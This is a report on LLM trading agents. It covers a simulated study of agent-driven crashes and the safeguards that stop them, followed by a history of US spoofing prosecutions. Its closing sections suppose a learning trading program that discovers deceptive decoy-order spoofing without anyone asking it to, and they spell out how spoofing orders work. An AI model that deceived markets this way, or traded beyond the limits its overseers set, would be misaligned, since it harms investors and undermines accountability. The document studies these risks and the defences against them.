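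A halt on one exchange would not have solved the problem, because prices would have kept moving on the others while customers of the halted exchange could not sell or hedge. When an exchange stops closing positions, losses may also grow beyond the traders' deposits, and somebody else then has to cover them. A coordinated halt would have reduced price movements on the other exchanges, but losses could still have exceeded deposits if prices reopened much lower. Limiting borrowing beforehand is safer, since a trader who has borrowed nothing cannot face a forced sale.

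### What a halt would need among LLM agents

A trading pause works best when it covers every market where the same asset trades, uses a current and accurate price, and lasts long enough for buyers to respond. August 2015 showed that it also needs a reopening auction that can reach a fair price in one step.

LLM agents that trade US shares during the day are subject to these halts, but many are too slow to help the market recover. TradingAgents, which typically takes more than four minutes to decide, could not respond within a 15-second limit state and would have time for only one decision in a five-minute pause. Agents that run every hour might miss the pause entirely, and their old orders could still trade afterwards. In a market-wide halt, Nasdaq keeps pending orders on its book unless the customer cancels them. Software outside the model should therefore cancel an agent's orders when a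 halt begins and require a new decision after it ends.

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to start overnight sessions on 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). Overnight, the exchanges will refuse orders priced more than 20 percent away from a reference price based on the previous day's trading, but reaching that limit will not pause the stock. A customer's agent could therefore lose nearly 20 percent on a thinly traded stock without any halt while the customer is asleep.

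An agent that moves crypto may use several exchanges, or blockchain contracts that no operator can pause. The company that runs the agents can stop them with a kill switch, but unlike a trading halt, this doesn't stop other traders.

Shopping is different because it often has no market price to measure against. The price of a hotel room depends on the date, the room and the cancellation terms. A shop that lists a $900 laptop at $9 by mistake can halt all sales of its own stock. But if thousands of agents bid up concert tickets across several resale sites, no single site can stop all of them.

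In a share auction, a pause gives other buyers time to arrive and correct the price. When a shopping agent is about to overpay for a room, no other traders will correct the mistake, so the pause has to give the customer time to cancel. If a purchase costs far more than the customer's stated budget or the seller's recent prices, the payment software could hold it until the customer approves it.

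## A simulated market of LLM traders

LLM agents that react alike may already have sold by the time a trading halt begins. Wang and Saxena ran the most direct test so far of how these agents behave in a crash and which safeguards stop them. They surveyed published designs for trading agents, measured how three models respond to bad news and falling prices, and simulated a market in which hundreds of agents respond the same way.

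### Safeguards missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena started with 127 papers and kept the 15 that describe a complete trading agent in enough detail to assess. None of the 15 describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to answer. No agent both records the source of a news item and requires a second source before acting on it. Fourteen of the agents read news, and twelve use models from the GPT-4 family, so a single false story could mislead most of them in the same way.

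A program may contain safeguards that its paper leaves out, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven designs whose code was public. None of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once losses reach a set level) outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of a written report. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk agent, but the released code contains neither.

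The seven releases are research prototypes, and none of them can send an order. Anyone who connects one to a brokerage account also has to add the limits. A US broker's own limits would probably not prevent the crashes in the simulation, because each simulated agent sells only 300 shares that its customer already owns.

### How three models reacted to bad news

Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 108 market descriptions, three times each. Every description gave the model a position of 300 shares and the stock's recent prices. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The descriptions also differed in the stock, the price change over the last five minutes (from −6 to +6 percent) and whether the position was new or already 3 percent below its purchase price. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold,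 with a number of shares.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, and DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

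The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold on it every time. Another was a false report from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on it, while Luna nearly always held, and its output usually stated that the report needed confirmation.

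When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases and often identified the hoax. It sold in 96 percent of cases when Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President". Gemini had apparently remembered the incident, so testing a model on famous hoaxes can make it look more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

### How the simulated market worked

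The simulation covered one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decisions were staggered across that period, and each agent bought or sold with the probabilities measured for its model. Other participants, called value traders, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

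That last figure explains much of what followed. If sellers offer *r* shares a second for long enough, the price settles about *r*/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them. This estimate can be compared with the simulated results:

| Seller | Shares | Period | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sell program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
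| Very large sell program | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after a false headline | up to 120,000 | 4 minutes | up to 6.3% | 9.6% |

The estimate is close for the two sell programs, which sell steadily. The agents' orders arrive in bursts, and the simulated price becomes up to five times as sensitive to orders when the market is volatile. Both deepen the fall.

The table's three rows show the experiment's three shocks. The false headline lowered the price by only 0.1 percent without agents. Wang and Saxena used the ordinary sell program to test whether agents would turn a small fall into a crash, and the very large one to imitate the flash crash of 2010. They ran each setting 50 times with up to 800 agents, and counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a crash.

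### One headline and two sell programs

The false headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used. With 400 agents, the investors ended up 5.2 percent worse off than if they had kept their shares. The price recovered within minutes, but by then many agents had sold near the bottom.

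The models responded differently to the sell programs. In the simulation of the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent because they sold as their losses grew. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8 percent, and with Luna agents it stayed at 9.2 percent. A firm that had tested only Luna could have concluded that LLM agents don't make crashes worse.

These results are based on only nine answers for each combination of news, price change and position. Wang and Saxena resampled the answers to check how much the small number mattered. The fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. But depending on the sample, 800 Gemini agents turned the ordinary sell program into a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs.

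### Four safeguards

The next table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under each safeguard.

| Safeguard | False headline | Ordinary sell program | Very large sell program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
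| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The automatic freeze blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute. It used a simple rule, so it did not have to wait for a model. After the false headline, the first few sales triggered the freeze before most of the other orders arrived.

The freeze's weakness was false alarms. Its threshold was three times the typical one-minute price movement in a calm market, which under the simulation's settings is a fall of roughly 20 cents on a $100 stock. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would have been unable to trade for about 24 minutes of a calm hour. A threshold of five typical movements reduced false alarms to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini.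 Together with the hard limits, this higher threshold still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

The hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent. They worked well against the sell programs because DeepSeek sold mainly when it was already losing money, and by then the limit had stopped it. They were less reliable after the headline, when agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6 percent of those runs still crashed. A model that tended to sell after a 1 percent loss would also sell before a 3 percent limit stopped it.

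Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but did nothing when agents reacted to prices. The protection also depended on no second source repeating the false story. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed. Checking only whether the source is well known would be weaker, since the real hoaxes arrived through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

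Limit Up-Limit Down, the price-band rule for US stocks, did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. During the very large sell program, the rule paused trading about twice per run. The pauses reduced the damage, but the DeepSeek agents still made the fall deeper.

### Why stopping helps and selling makes things worse

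Wang and Saxena also tested a loss limit that sells the position, as many investors would expect it to. With the same 3 percent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

In the simulation, selling one share lowers the price by at least $0.0004. If 400 agents sell all their 120,000 shares almost at once, the price drops by about $48 before the value traders can buy many of the shares. The agents don't need to start selling together, because the first sales push the price past other agents' stop-loss limits. Adding the automatic freeze didn't help because the stop-loss sales bypassed it, and all 150 runs with the very large sell program collapsed.

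The size of this collapse is probably exaggerated. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different limits, so fewer of their stop-losses would trigger at once. But the mechanism is realistic and resembles the chain of stop orders in the 2010 flash crash. Setting a stop-loss by default for thousands of customers may therefore be dangerous, even if it is sensible for any one of them.

A limit that only stops the agent leaves the customer holding a losing position. In the simulation, holding was usually better than selling. When Wang and Saxena made the stock's true value fall by 8 percent, agents without safeguards sold so much that the price fell 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value. Investors using these agents finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who had held their shares.

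But the simulated bad news came all at once, and the price soon returned to the new value. A real company's shares can keep falling for weeks, so the customer needs an alert and a way to sell without the agent.

Faster agents made the crash worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the very large sell program made the price fall 35.9 percent instead of 17.3. The agents had the same number of shares to sell but sold them sooner, leaving the value traders less time to buy. With the automatic freeze and hard limits in place, the fall stayed at 9.2 percent even with the faster agents.

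### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated stock is thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. In deeper markets, causing a crash took proportionately more agents. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents caused a crash after the headline in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts.

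That comparison probably overstates the risk. All 1,500 agents would have to follow the same model's decisions, and each would have to own $30,000 of the same stock. If the average holding were $3,000, the same amount of selling would take 15,000 agents, or about 10 percent of the accounts. Concentration on that scale is more plausible in a small, fashionable stock than in most others, and fewer agents could have the same effect on a small stock.

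The timing of the agents' decisions matters as much as the number of agents. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97 percent. Many real agents run less often than this. If 400 agents checked the news once an hour at scattered times, they would sell about 33 shares a second, which would lower the price by only about 40 cents. News alerts that trigger every agent at once would remove this protection.

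The crash also depended on each agent selling everything in one order. When each agent split its sale into four orders over 240 seconds, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, but 400 still crashed it in every run. An execution program that spreads each sale over several hours would probably help much more.

Varying the agents' instructions had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena gave them five investor personalities, including a buy-and-hold saver and a momentum trader, who follows price trends. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the share of headline runs that crashed fell to 4 percent, but with 400 it remained 100 percent. With 400 Luna agents, the ordinary sell program had never caused a crash, but once the agents had personalities it caused one in every run, because the momentum traders sold as prices fell.

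Most of the simulation used the recorded answers instead of calling a model for each decision. In a smaller check, Luna made fresh decisions using prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the recorded answers.

The simulation may be too optimistic because it assumes that value traders always know what the stock is worth and never leave the market. In 2010, many buyers withdrew or reached their limits. The number of agents needed for a crash could be higher or lower than in the simulation. The comparison between safeguards is more reliable, because the combination of automatic freeze and hard limits stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents in all 15 settings that Wang and Saxena tried.

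### Do LLM traders really act alike?

Other experiments have found LLM traders calmer than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that they usually kept prices near an asset's fundamental value in a type of experiment where human traders often produce bubbles. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals, replacing them with four LLMs. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier traders' decisions. The LLMs' decisions matched their own clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals.

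These findings are consistent with the simulated crash. Hansen and Lee defined herding as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders, and they set aside the risk of many investors using similar models. Wang and Saxena's agents all responded in the same way to the same headline, without needing to copy each other. The tighter clustering of results in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* points to the same weakness, since traders who think alike can all be right or wrong at the same time.

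Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that LLM traders could make prices in a simulated market more or less accurate, depending on the information they received. When the traders received a reasonably accurate estimate of the asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only LLM traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. This was a severe test, because the comments also told the LLM traders to trade on the lower value.

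Ross and colleagues also measured how far different models shared the same habits. They gave seven models 64 trading situations, removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain, and compared what was left. If these leftovers have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average across *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. In their data, *σ*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding more similar models would remove at most about half of the variance.

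Leftovers were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. This suggests that using models from several companies is a weak safeguard. But the evidence is limited because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The weakest models may also have acted erratically, which would lower their correlation with the other models.

Wang and Saxena's results on diversity are more mixed. Mixing their three models did not prevent the headline crash, because all three sold on the headline. It did reduce the fall during the very large sell program from 17.3 to 12.8 percent, because Luna did not sell when prices fell. Diversity helps only when some models respond differently to the event, and a firm can't know in advance which event it will face.

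LLM traders can also misprice an asset without false news. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) ran a simulated market in which eight GPT-4o agents traded an asset worth $28. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed far too high for all 15 rounds when it started at $56. Two agents were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic, which may explain part of the difference. Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their instructions even when this lost money. He also warned that similar models could make similar trades at the same time, but did not measure that risk.

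*Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that bubbles can form without an outside shock, even when the models prone to them are a minority of traders. Wang and Saxena's automatic freeze reacts only to falling prices, so it would not stop a bubble from growing. A loss limit would not trigger while the agents were making money. A position cap would at least limit how much each agent could buy before the price fell.

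## The spoofing prosecutions

A loss limit does not stop a program that makes money by deceiving other traders, and the program's owner has no reason to use a kill switch. Spoofing is the best-documented misconduct of this kind. US prosecutors have charged traders who used programs to spoof, a developer who wrote such a program for someone else, and two large trading firms. In each case they had to prove what a person intended when an order was placed. Intent is hardest to prove when a program has found the strategy by itself.

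### How a false order moves a price

Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares cheaply. The table shows the order book before and after the spoofer acts.

| Price | Waiting orders before | Waiting orders after |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10.03 | 400 to sell | 3,400 to sell |
| $10.02 | 300 to sell | 3,300 to sell |
| $10.01 | 200 to sell | 200 to sell |
| $10.00 | 200 to buy | 200 to buy |
| $9.99 | 300 to buy | 400 to buy |
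| $9.98 | 400 to buy | 400 to buy |

The spoofer has placed one genuine order, to buy 100 shares at $9.99, and two false ones, to sell 3,000 shares each at $10.02 and $10.03. Before these orders, the book had 900 shares on each side. Now it shows 6,900 for sale and buyers for only 1,000, so other traders expect the price to fall. The buyers at $10.00 cancel, and a worried shareholder sells 400 shares at $9.99. That sale fills the orders for 300 shares that were ahead of the spoofer's at that price, then the spoofer's order for 100.

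The spoofer then cancels the false orders, and the other buyers return. The spoofer repeats the trick with false buy orders, sells the 100 shares at $10.02, and makes $3. Someone who bought at the ask and sold at the bid without spoofing would have lost $1.

A spoofer risks having someone accept the false orders. A spoofer who sold all 6,000 shares would be short about $60,000 of stock, and each one-cent rise in the price would cost $60, 20 times the profit from the whole cycle. A spoofing program therefore needs a way to keep its large orders from trading. That feature became some of the best evidence in court against the people who used it.

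### The 2010 ban and its test of intent

Congress banned spoofing on US futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, two months after the flash crash. The Act defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

A trader spoofs by placing an order while already meaning to cancel it, even if part of it happens to trade. Cancelling an identical order a second after placing it is not spoofing if the trader hoped it would trade and cancelled because the price moved. In guidance from May 2013, the CFTC added that a single order can be enough, and that it does not have to show an intent to manipulate the price. It does have to show more than recklessness, because spoofing requires an intent to cancel.

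Congress worded the bans alongside the spoofing ban differently. One forbids buying at a price above the lowest available offer, and the CFTC applies it whatever the trader intended. Another forbids disrupting trading around the market's close, and reckless disregard is enough to break it. Congress therefore had other standards available when it wrote the spoofing test, which is relevant to proposals to change that test.

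### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes one cycle in copper futures. Coscia wanted to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, above the market price. The software placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, and the five contracts sold. It then placed an order to buy five contracts at $3.2750, along with orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices. The small order traded, and the software cancelled the large ones.

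The whole cycle took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts came to $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times in various markets, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as any of them traded in part or the small order traded in full. When asked in an earlier deposition why only the large orders had such rules, Coscia said the software was just programmed that way.

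The trading records matched the design:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filled on CME | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders |

The difference between Coscia's large and small orders was more revealing than a high cancellation rate. His lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so a high rate by itself would have proved little. A compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader the exchange examined in that period who had two order sizes with two different cancellation rates.

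Coscia argued in his defence that his orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them, and at times they exposed him to as much as $50 million of risk. The jury convicted him on every count of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague to be constitutional. He said that the words in brackets were only an example of spoofing, that no CFTC rule explained the term, and that prosecutors could charge whomever they liked among the many traders who cancel orders. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected these arguments in 2017. It held that the words in brackets defined spoofing and that the need to prove intent limited whom prosecutors could charge. It also held that because the ban clearly covered Coscia's own conduct, he could not challenge it on behalf of traders in doubtful cases.

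The court distinguished spoofing from lawful orders that come with conditions. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is canceled unless it can trade in full immediately, but the trader wants it to trade. Ripple reasoned that Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. The distinction is sound but narrow in practice, because market makers also write programs that cancel orders after a few milliseconds or when another order trades. Coscia's rules were incriminating because together they covered almost every way a large order could have traded. The case would have been much harder to prove if the program had been less thorough and Park had not testified.

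### Navinder Sarao's modified software

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. According to *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, he asked his broker in June 2009 for a technician who could add "a cancel if close function" to his trading software. This function would cancel an order when the market price came near it. He also wanted to place several orders at different prices with one click.

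The resulting program typically placed five sell orders at neighbouring prices, with the lowest at least two price steps above the best offer. When the best offer moved, the program moved all five orders with it, usually within half a second, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted to switching on this "dynamic layering" about 3,653 times between 2009 and 2014.

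Another program exploited the way CME queues orders. Orders at the same price are filled first come, first served, and increasing an order's size sends it to the back of the queue. Whenever other traders joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program added one contract to it, which moved it behind theirs. He could then display a large order at the best price with little risk that it would trade. He also manually placed orders for 2,000 contracts, the largest size CME allowed, and cancelled most of them within two seconds. CME's size cap can stop a mistyped order, but it only limited how large each of Sarao's spoof orders could be.

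Sarao admitted making about $12.9 million from these methods. LaBerta put Sarao's total profit from E-minis between 2010 and 2014 at about $40 million.

In March 2010, the exchange, CME, told Sarao's broker that it had rejected 1,613 of his messages within five minutes because they referred to orders no longer in the order book. The broker's compliance staff found that Sarao was using an automated program to delete huge numbers of orders, and someone at the firm told him that this was not allowed. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, CME reminded him that orders placed before the market opened had to be genuine. He later told his broker that he had phoned the exchange and told its staff to "kiss my ass".

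He went on spoofing for almost four more years. CME and his broker both had evidence of a suspicious pattern. CME could have refused his orders and the broker could have closed his account, but neither forced him to stop.

### How much Sarao contributed to the crash

On 6 May 2010, Sarao ran dynamic layering continuously from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. Eastern Time. His false orders grew from 3,000 to 3,600 contracts and made up 20 to 29 percent of the visible sell side. He changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. His changes that day covered more contracts than those of all other E-mini traders combined. He earned about $879,000.

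The government's consultants found that the visible order book typically contained about 3,000 more contracts for sale than for purchase when Sarao's program was on, and about 500 more when it was off. Their expert concluded that the price was artificially low while the program ran and usually recovered when it stopped. On this account, Sarao helped create the imbalance that made the market fragile.

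The timing does not fit well with the claim that Sarao's orders caused the crash. He cancelled the layered orders at 2:40:12, nearly two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began, though he kept placing smaller false orders until about 2:45. He had also used the same method on many other days without a crash. The consultants examined almost 400 trading days and found that he used it on about 63 percent of them.

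Aldrich and colleagues tested the claimed effect on prices directly. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the best offer. On the days they sampled, imbalances at that distance had little or no relationship with later price movements. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to the imbalance and left the market, but they argued that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash.

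Sarao probably contributed little, if anything, to the crash of 6 May 2010. His plea agreement describes the false orders he placed that day but does not attribute the crash to him. Prosecutors could not charge him with spoofing for those orders because Congress had not yet banned it. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing, for five sell orders worth $140 million in total that he placed and cancelled on 10 March 2014, and one count of wire fraud, which covered the whole scheme.

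Prosecutors had charged Sarao with 22 counts, which carried up to 380 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to two, for which the sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In January 2020, after he had spent four months in a London jail, the judge gave him a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that she cited his acceptance of responsibility, his agreement to forfeit almost $13 million and his help with other cases. He had also agreed to a $25.7 million civil penalty and a ban on trading derivatives, according to Markets Media.

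### Jitesh Thakkar and the liability of toolmakers

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Sarao with a "Back-of-Book" function, which kept an order at the back of its queue and cancelled the rest of the order as soon as any part of it traded. Thakkar never placed a false order himself, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy to spoof and two counts of spoofing against him.

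At trial in 2019, Thakkar's lawyers argued that the software had lawful uses, such as imitating "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them. They compared Thakkar to someone who sells a phone that the buyer later uses in a drug deal. Halfway through the trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge because prosecutors had shown no agreement between Thakkar and Sarao. He had also declined to tell jurors that they could convict Thakkar for deliberately ignoring a high probability that Sarao would use the software for spoofing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. The jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal on the remaining counts. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

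The CFTC had more success with a civil claim against the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) finds that Edge knew what the software was for. Its staff had watched Sarao demonstrate in a simulation how he wanted orders placed and cancelled. They wrote in their specification that he "doesn't want to be hit" on those orders, meaning he did not want them to trade. Edge agreed to these findings without admitting or denying them, so no court tested them at trial. It paid $72,600, three times its $24,200 in gains, and accepted a two-year ban on programming for the futures markets. The CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself, according to Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*.

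*The Jitesh Thakkar Case*, an opinion column in WatersTechnology, warned that such cases would have a chilling effect on developers. The outcome gives developers of general-purpose tools little reason to worry, but those who build to order face more risk. A cancel button has many honest uses, but it is much harder to think of an honest trader who wants an order to be visible, stay last in line and be cancelled at the first trade. A developer who receives such a request should ask when the customer would want the order to trade, and decline the work if there is no good answer.

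### Fines for trading firms

Firms whose employees had spoofed paid the largest penalties. In November 2019, the high-frequency trading firm Tower Research Capital agreed to pay about $67 million over false orders that three former traders had placed in share-index futures. In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over about eight years of spoofing in the markets for precious metals and US government bonds. That sum consisted of $436 million in penalties, $312 million for victims and $172 million in surrendered profits.

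Both firms signed three-year deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the firm keeps its promises. The firms had to cooperate with investigations, improve their compliance programs and report on their progress. JPMorgan did not have to accept an independent monitor.

The CFTC also supported sparing Tower an automatic disqualification under securities law. Commissioner Rostin Behnam had "extreme reservations" about this because of the "unprecedented levels of spoofing" at the firm, according to Mondaq's *CFTC and DOJ Sanction Proprietary Trading Firm for Spoofing*.

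### Did prosecution work?

Electronic records made these cases possible. Every order on CME carries a code that identifies the trader, and the exchange keeps a record of every order, including those that never trade. In 2014 Sarao told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that he only rarely placed orders that moved with the market price, but he later admitted to placing nearly 20,000. Records at a broker he used from 2012 showed that an automated program had placed more than 99 percent of his layered orders.

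But someone still has to investigate the records. CME warned Sarao's broker in March 2010, and police didn't arrest Sarao until April 2015. The law firm Hagens Berman credits a whistleblower it represented with helping to bring the case.

Even a large fine deters less when the chance of being caught is low. If a spoofer gains *G* and pays *F* when caught, spoofing is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below *G*/*F*. If *G* is the profits surrendered, that threshold is about 19 percent for JPMorgan, 16 percent for Tower, and 33 percent for Sarao, who owed about $38.6 million in all. These figures leave out prison and damage to reputation, which may worry traders more than fines do. They also assume that the spoofer can pay, but fraudsters had taken most of Sarao's trading profits, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*.

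The direct evidence on deterrence is weak. Coscia began spoofing a year after Congress banned it, and Sarao continued despite the ban and repeated warnings. Traders who decided not to spoof because of these cases left no record, so nobody can count them. Prosecutors argued that more jail time for Sarao would not deter others, but they were seeking leniency for a cooperative witness.

Enforcement intensified in 2018, when the CFTC announced a Spoofing Task Force and three banks paid $46.6 million in penalties, according to *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019). Trials remained risky for prosecutors, who by April 2019 had won the case against Coscia but lost those against Thakkar and Andre Flotron. A jury acquitted Flotron of conspiracy. In 2022, prosecutors won convictions against two former JPMorgan precious metals traders.

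Enforcement has since become less visible. In February 2025 the CFTC merged its specialist enforcement task forces into two, which concentrate on fraud. That September it fined the trader Brett Falloon and the firm Flatiron Futures Traders $200,000 for spoofing in share-index futures and banned Falloon from trading for 12 months, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025). The false orders had been placed about three years earlier, in 2022. Given such a delay, a low number of cases in 2025 or 2026 could mean that spoofing had become rarer, that regulators had other priorities, or that they had not yet brought the cases.

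### When a program finds the strategy by itself

Suppose a firm gives a learning program a monetary objective and lets it place and cancel orders. The program learns that large orders on one side of the book help its small orders on the other, as some programs have done in experiments. Nobody asked for a decoy or wrote a rule to cancel the large orders. Prosecutors would have the statistics but not the other main kinds of evidence they used against Coscia.

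The US ban applies to a person who places orders intending to cancel them, and a program is not a legal person. Its developer may have known nothing about this market, and its owner may have wanted only profit. A company's intent normally comes from its employees, so if no employee intended to cancel the orders, the company probably didn't either. The ban would then not cover a pattern of orders that does the same harm as Coscia's.

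This gap closes when an owner sees and understands the pattern but leaves the program running, because the owner's plan then includes cancelling the next large order. A warning from an exchange can therefore turn an innocent owner into a guilty one, so owners have a reason not to check what their programs are doing.

Legal scholars have criticised the law's reliance on intent. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit automated trading badly. Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the current rules do too little to deter manipulation by algorithms, especially ones that learn. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl reached a similar conclusion in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), reasoning that an opaque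 model can break the link between a person's intention and a trade.

One remedy is to make recklessness enough for liability. An owner who knew that a program might learn to spoof, and ran it without checking, could then no longer use deliberate ignorance as a defence. The CFTC's general anti-fraud rule already covers reckless deception. The main objection is that honest market makers also run programs that cancel nearly all their orders. If the law did not define adequate checks, they might post fewer orders to avoid liability, which would make trading more expensive for everyone. Requiring tests for patterns like Coscia's would reduce that uncertainty.

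Another option is to punish firms for failing to supervise their programs, whatever the programs or their owners intended. Prosecutors would need to show only that a firm lacked reasonable monitoring. CFTC rules already require supervision, but only by registered firms. Sarao was an individual trader, and Tower had not previously registered, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and DOJ Sanction Proprietary Trading Firm for Spoofing*. Supervision can also become a paperwork exercise, as Knight Capital's annual reviews did.

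A ban based on effects would not depend on intent. EU law already works partly this way, since orders likely to give misleading signals can count as manipulation without proof of intent. However, effects can be as hard to prove as intentions. In Sarao's case, the government's expert disagreed with Aldrich and colleagues about whether thousands of false orders had moved the price at all. A ban on a measurable pattern, such as large orders that almost never trade, would be easier to apply. But a program trained to make money could learn to let just enough of its large orders trade to stay within the rule.

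A duty to supervise is probably the best starting point for programs that learn, because it falls on someone who can inspect the orders and stop the program. For an ordinary customer's LLM agent, that would usually be the broker. Prosecutors could still use the intent test against people who ask for decoy orders.

### What an LLM agent's prompts and logs could prove

A prompt can be better evidence than a programmer's memory. If a user writes "make it look as if there are lots of sellers while you buy", the log records those words and the time. Coscia's prosecutors needed Park to describe a similar conversation. But a prompt containing only "make money" is almost no evidence of spoofing.

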